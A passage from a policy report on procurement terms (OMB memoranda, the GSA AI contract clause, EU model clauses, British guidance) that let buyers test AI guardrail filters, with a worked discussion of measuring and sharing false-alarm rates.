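A third memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), deals with political bias and accuracy in large language models (LLMs). It requires agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or system, user guides and a way to send feedback. Agencies may also ask which outputs the safety filters restrict and whether a reseller has added classifiers. They must request information even when the model is part of a larger product. But an agency could meet all these requirements without learning a filter's error rate or running any test.

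The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, has gone further with an AI clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause is a temporary policy that applies until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It lets the government run automated assessments of an LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors the government chooses, and stop using the LLM at any time.

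*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a commentary for private buyers, explains that the tests can cover the system as the contractor has set it up for government users. That would include a filter supplied as part of a chatbot. The contractor has to make its "best efforts" to provide the tools for these tests. An earlier draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), said the contractor "must" provide them.

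The clause also overrides conflicting commercial terms, including those a user accepts by clicking, as the law firm Wiley points out in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A benchmarking ban in the contractor's standard terms therefore shouldn't stop a government test.

It is less clear whether the clause covers a filter bought on its own. According to Wiley, it applies to LLMs, chatbots, agents and similar products in which an LLM is a material feature. A filter built on an LLM might qualify, but a small classifier probably doesn't. The June draft explicitly included filters inside a larger system. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, quotes the draft's definition of an LLM system, which listed "guardrails" and "monitoring systems" among the parts.

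Contractors must tell the government within seven days of identifying a material change that weakens safety guardrails or degrades performance. Zava points out that this is not advance warning, since the change may already be in use. The wording also covers missed attacks more clearly than false alarms. If an update made a filter block twice as many harmless questions, the agency would have to argue that this degraded performance.

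When a contractor replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let the government try the new one alongside the old for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. If another company controls the change, the contractor need only notify the government within five business days of learning of it and make its best efforts to arrange access. Objecting to the June draft, the Business Software Alliance said that contractors can't "flow up" requirements to the companies that develop the models. A contractor that resells another company's filter has the same problem, so an agency that cares about the filter may need a direct agreement with the filter's vendor.

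Vendors and the government have also disagreed about secret tests. According to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), the June draft let the government keep its benchmarks secret unless it used them to take action against a contractor over bias. The Business Software Alliance wanted widely available tests instead, because its members can't fix faults they can't see and a secret test may contain bad labels. But vendors can train on a widely available test. The draft's compromise is sensible, and a private buyer could copy it by keeping its test messages secret until it makes a claim under the warranty.

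### EU and British rules

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI are optional terms that public bodies can attach to a contract. A network of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published the current versions in March 2025, a full one for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other systems. The full version lets the public body, or someone acting for it, audit whether the supplier is meeting its obligations. It also leaves the parties to specify how accurate the system must be. Most chatbot filters would not be high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but a city council could still copy the full version's terms and name the filter as part of the system.

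Britain relies on guidance, mainly its 2020 guidelines for AI procurement and the *AI Playbook* of February 2025. They encourage departments to plan for testing throughout a system's life but don't require an independent test. A procurement notice on AI transparency, PPN 017, mostly concerns suppliers that use AI to write bids or deliver services.

Britain's Procurement Act 2023 contains a more useful rule, though it isn't specific to AI. Public bodies must normally set at least three performance indicators for contracts worth more than £5 million and publish an assessment of the supplier against them every year. A department could make the guardrail's false positive rate one of these indicators. The public currently gets no information about these errors, so the assessment would help even if it gave only a rating and not a count.

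| Rules | Require an independent test? | Allow the buyer to test or audit? | Cover a filter inside a larger service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB M-25-21 and M-25-22 | No, though high-impact AI needs testing and a review inside the agency | Yes, if the agency arranges it | Yes, if the rules apply to the whole system |
| OMB M-26-04 | No | It provides for documents, not tests | Yes, but details of filters are optional |
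| GSA clause | No | Yes, with automated tests | Probably, if an LLM is a material feature of the service |
| EU model clauses | No | Yes, in the full version | Yes, if the contract names it |
| British guidance | No | It encourages testing but gives no contractual right | Yes, if the buyer includes it |

Public buyers may learn little about a guardrail product unless they ask. One example is the description of Amazon's AI service on G-Cloud 15, a British government marketplace for cloud services. *Amazon Bedrock* describes Guardrails as "built-in safeguards against harmful content" that help "ensure responsible AI deployment", but gives no error rate, threshold or test result for them. It does give figures for possible savings, such as up to 90% from one feature and 30% from another. A council comparing services on this information could estimate its bill but not how many residents the filter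 would wrongly block.

### Small buyers and shared results

Zava recommends that private buyers borrow the structure of the GSA clause without assuming they have GSA's bargaining power. A charity that buys a filter online with a credit card, for example, can't renegotiate the contract. But a small buyer can still choose a vendor whose standard terms allow testing, test the filter during a free trial, and pay monthly so that it can leave after a bad update. It can also buy through a larger organisation, such as a university consortium, that has negotiated better terms.

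Buyers waste a lot of work by testing separately. If 100 banks each labelled 4,000 messages at 20 seconds per message, they would spend more than 2,200 hours in total, and many would learn roughly the same thing. Vendors can also fairly complain that each customer may want its own meetings, settings and explanations.

Buyers in other fields already share assessments of their suppliers. FedRAMP, a US programme, lets many agencies reuse one security assessment of a cloud service. European supervisors allow banks to pool their audits of a common supplier. In memorandum M-26-04, OMB promises agencies a shared repository of good practice and sample contract terms, which they could also use to share test results.

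Pooling results can hide one buyer's problem. Suppose five banks each test the same filter on 2,000 harmless messages. Four find 8 false alarms each, and the fifth, which has many customers who mix two languages in their messages, finds 40. The combined rate is 72 false alarms in 10,000 messages, or 0.72%, which would pass the test in the table. The fifth bank's rate is 2%, a clear breach of a 1% limit. The banks should therefore publish each result separately, with the filter's version, settings and type of traffic.

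Buyers that publish their test results can keep the messages private. A small buyer could start with the published result closest to its own situation, then check a few hundred of its own messages. If it found no false alarms in 300, the rule of three would put the false-alarm rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Even one false alarm would leave it uncertain whether the rate was below 1%. Labelling 300 messages takes less than two hours.

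Large buyers have less reason to share test results, because they pay for the test and their competitors benefit. A vendor might also offer a discount in return for silence, and an individual bank could rationally accept it. Public bodies can more easily refuse, because freedom-of-information laws limit what they can promise to keep secret. Those laws often protect commercially sensitive information, however. A government that pays for a test with public money could make publication a condition of the contract.
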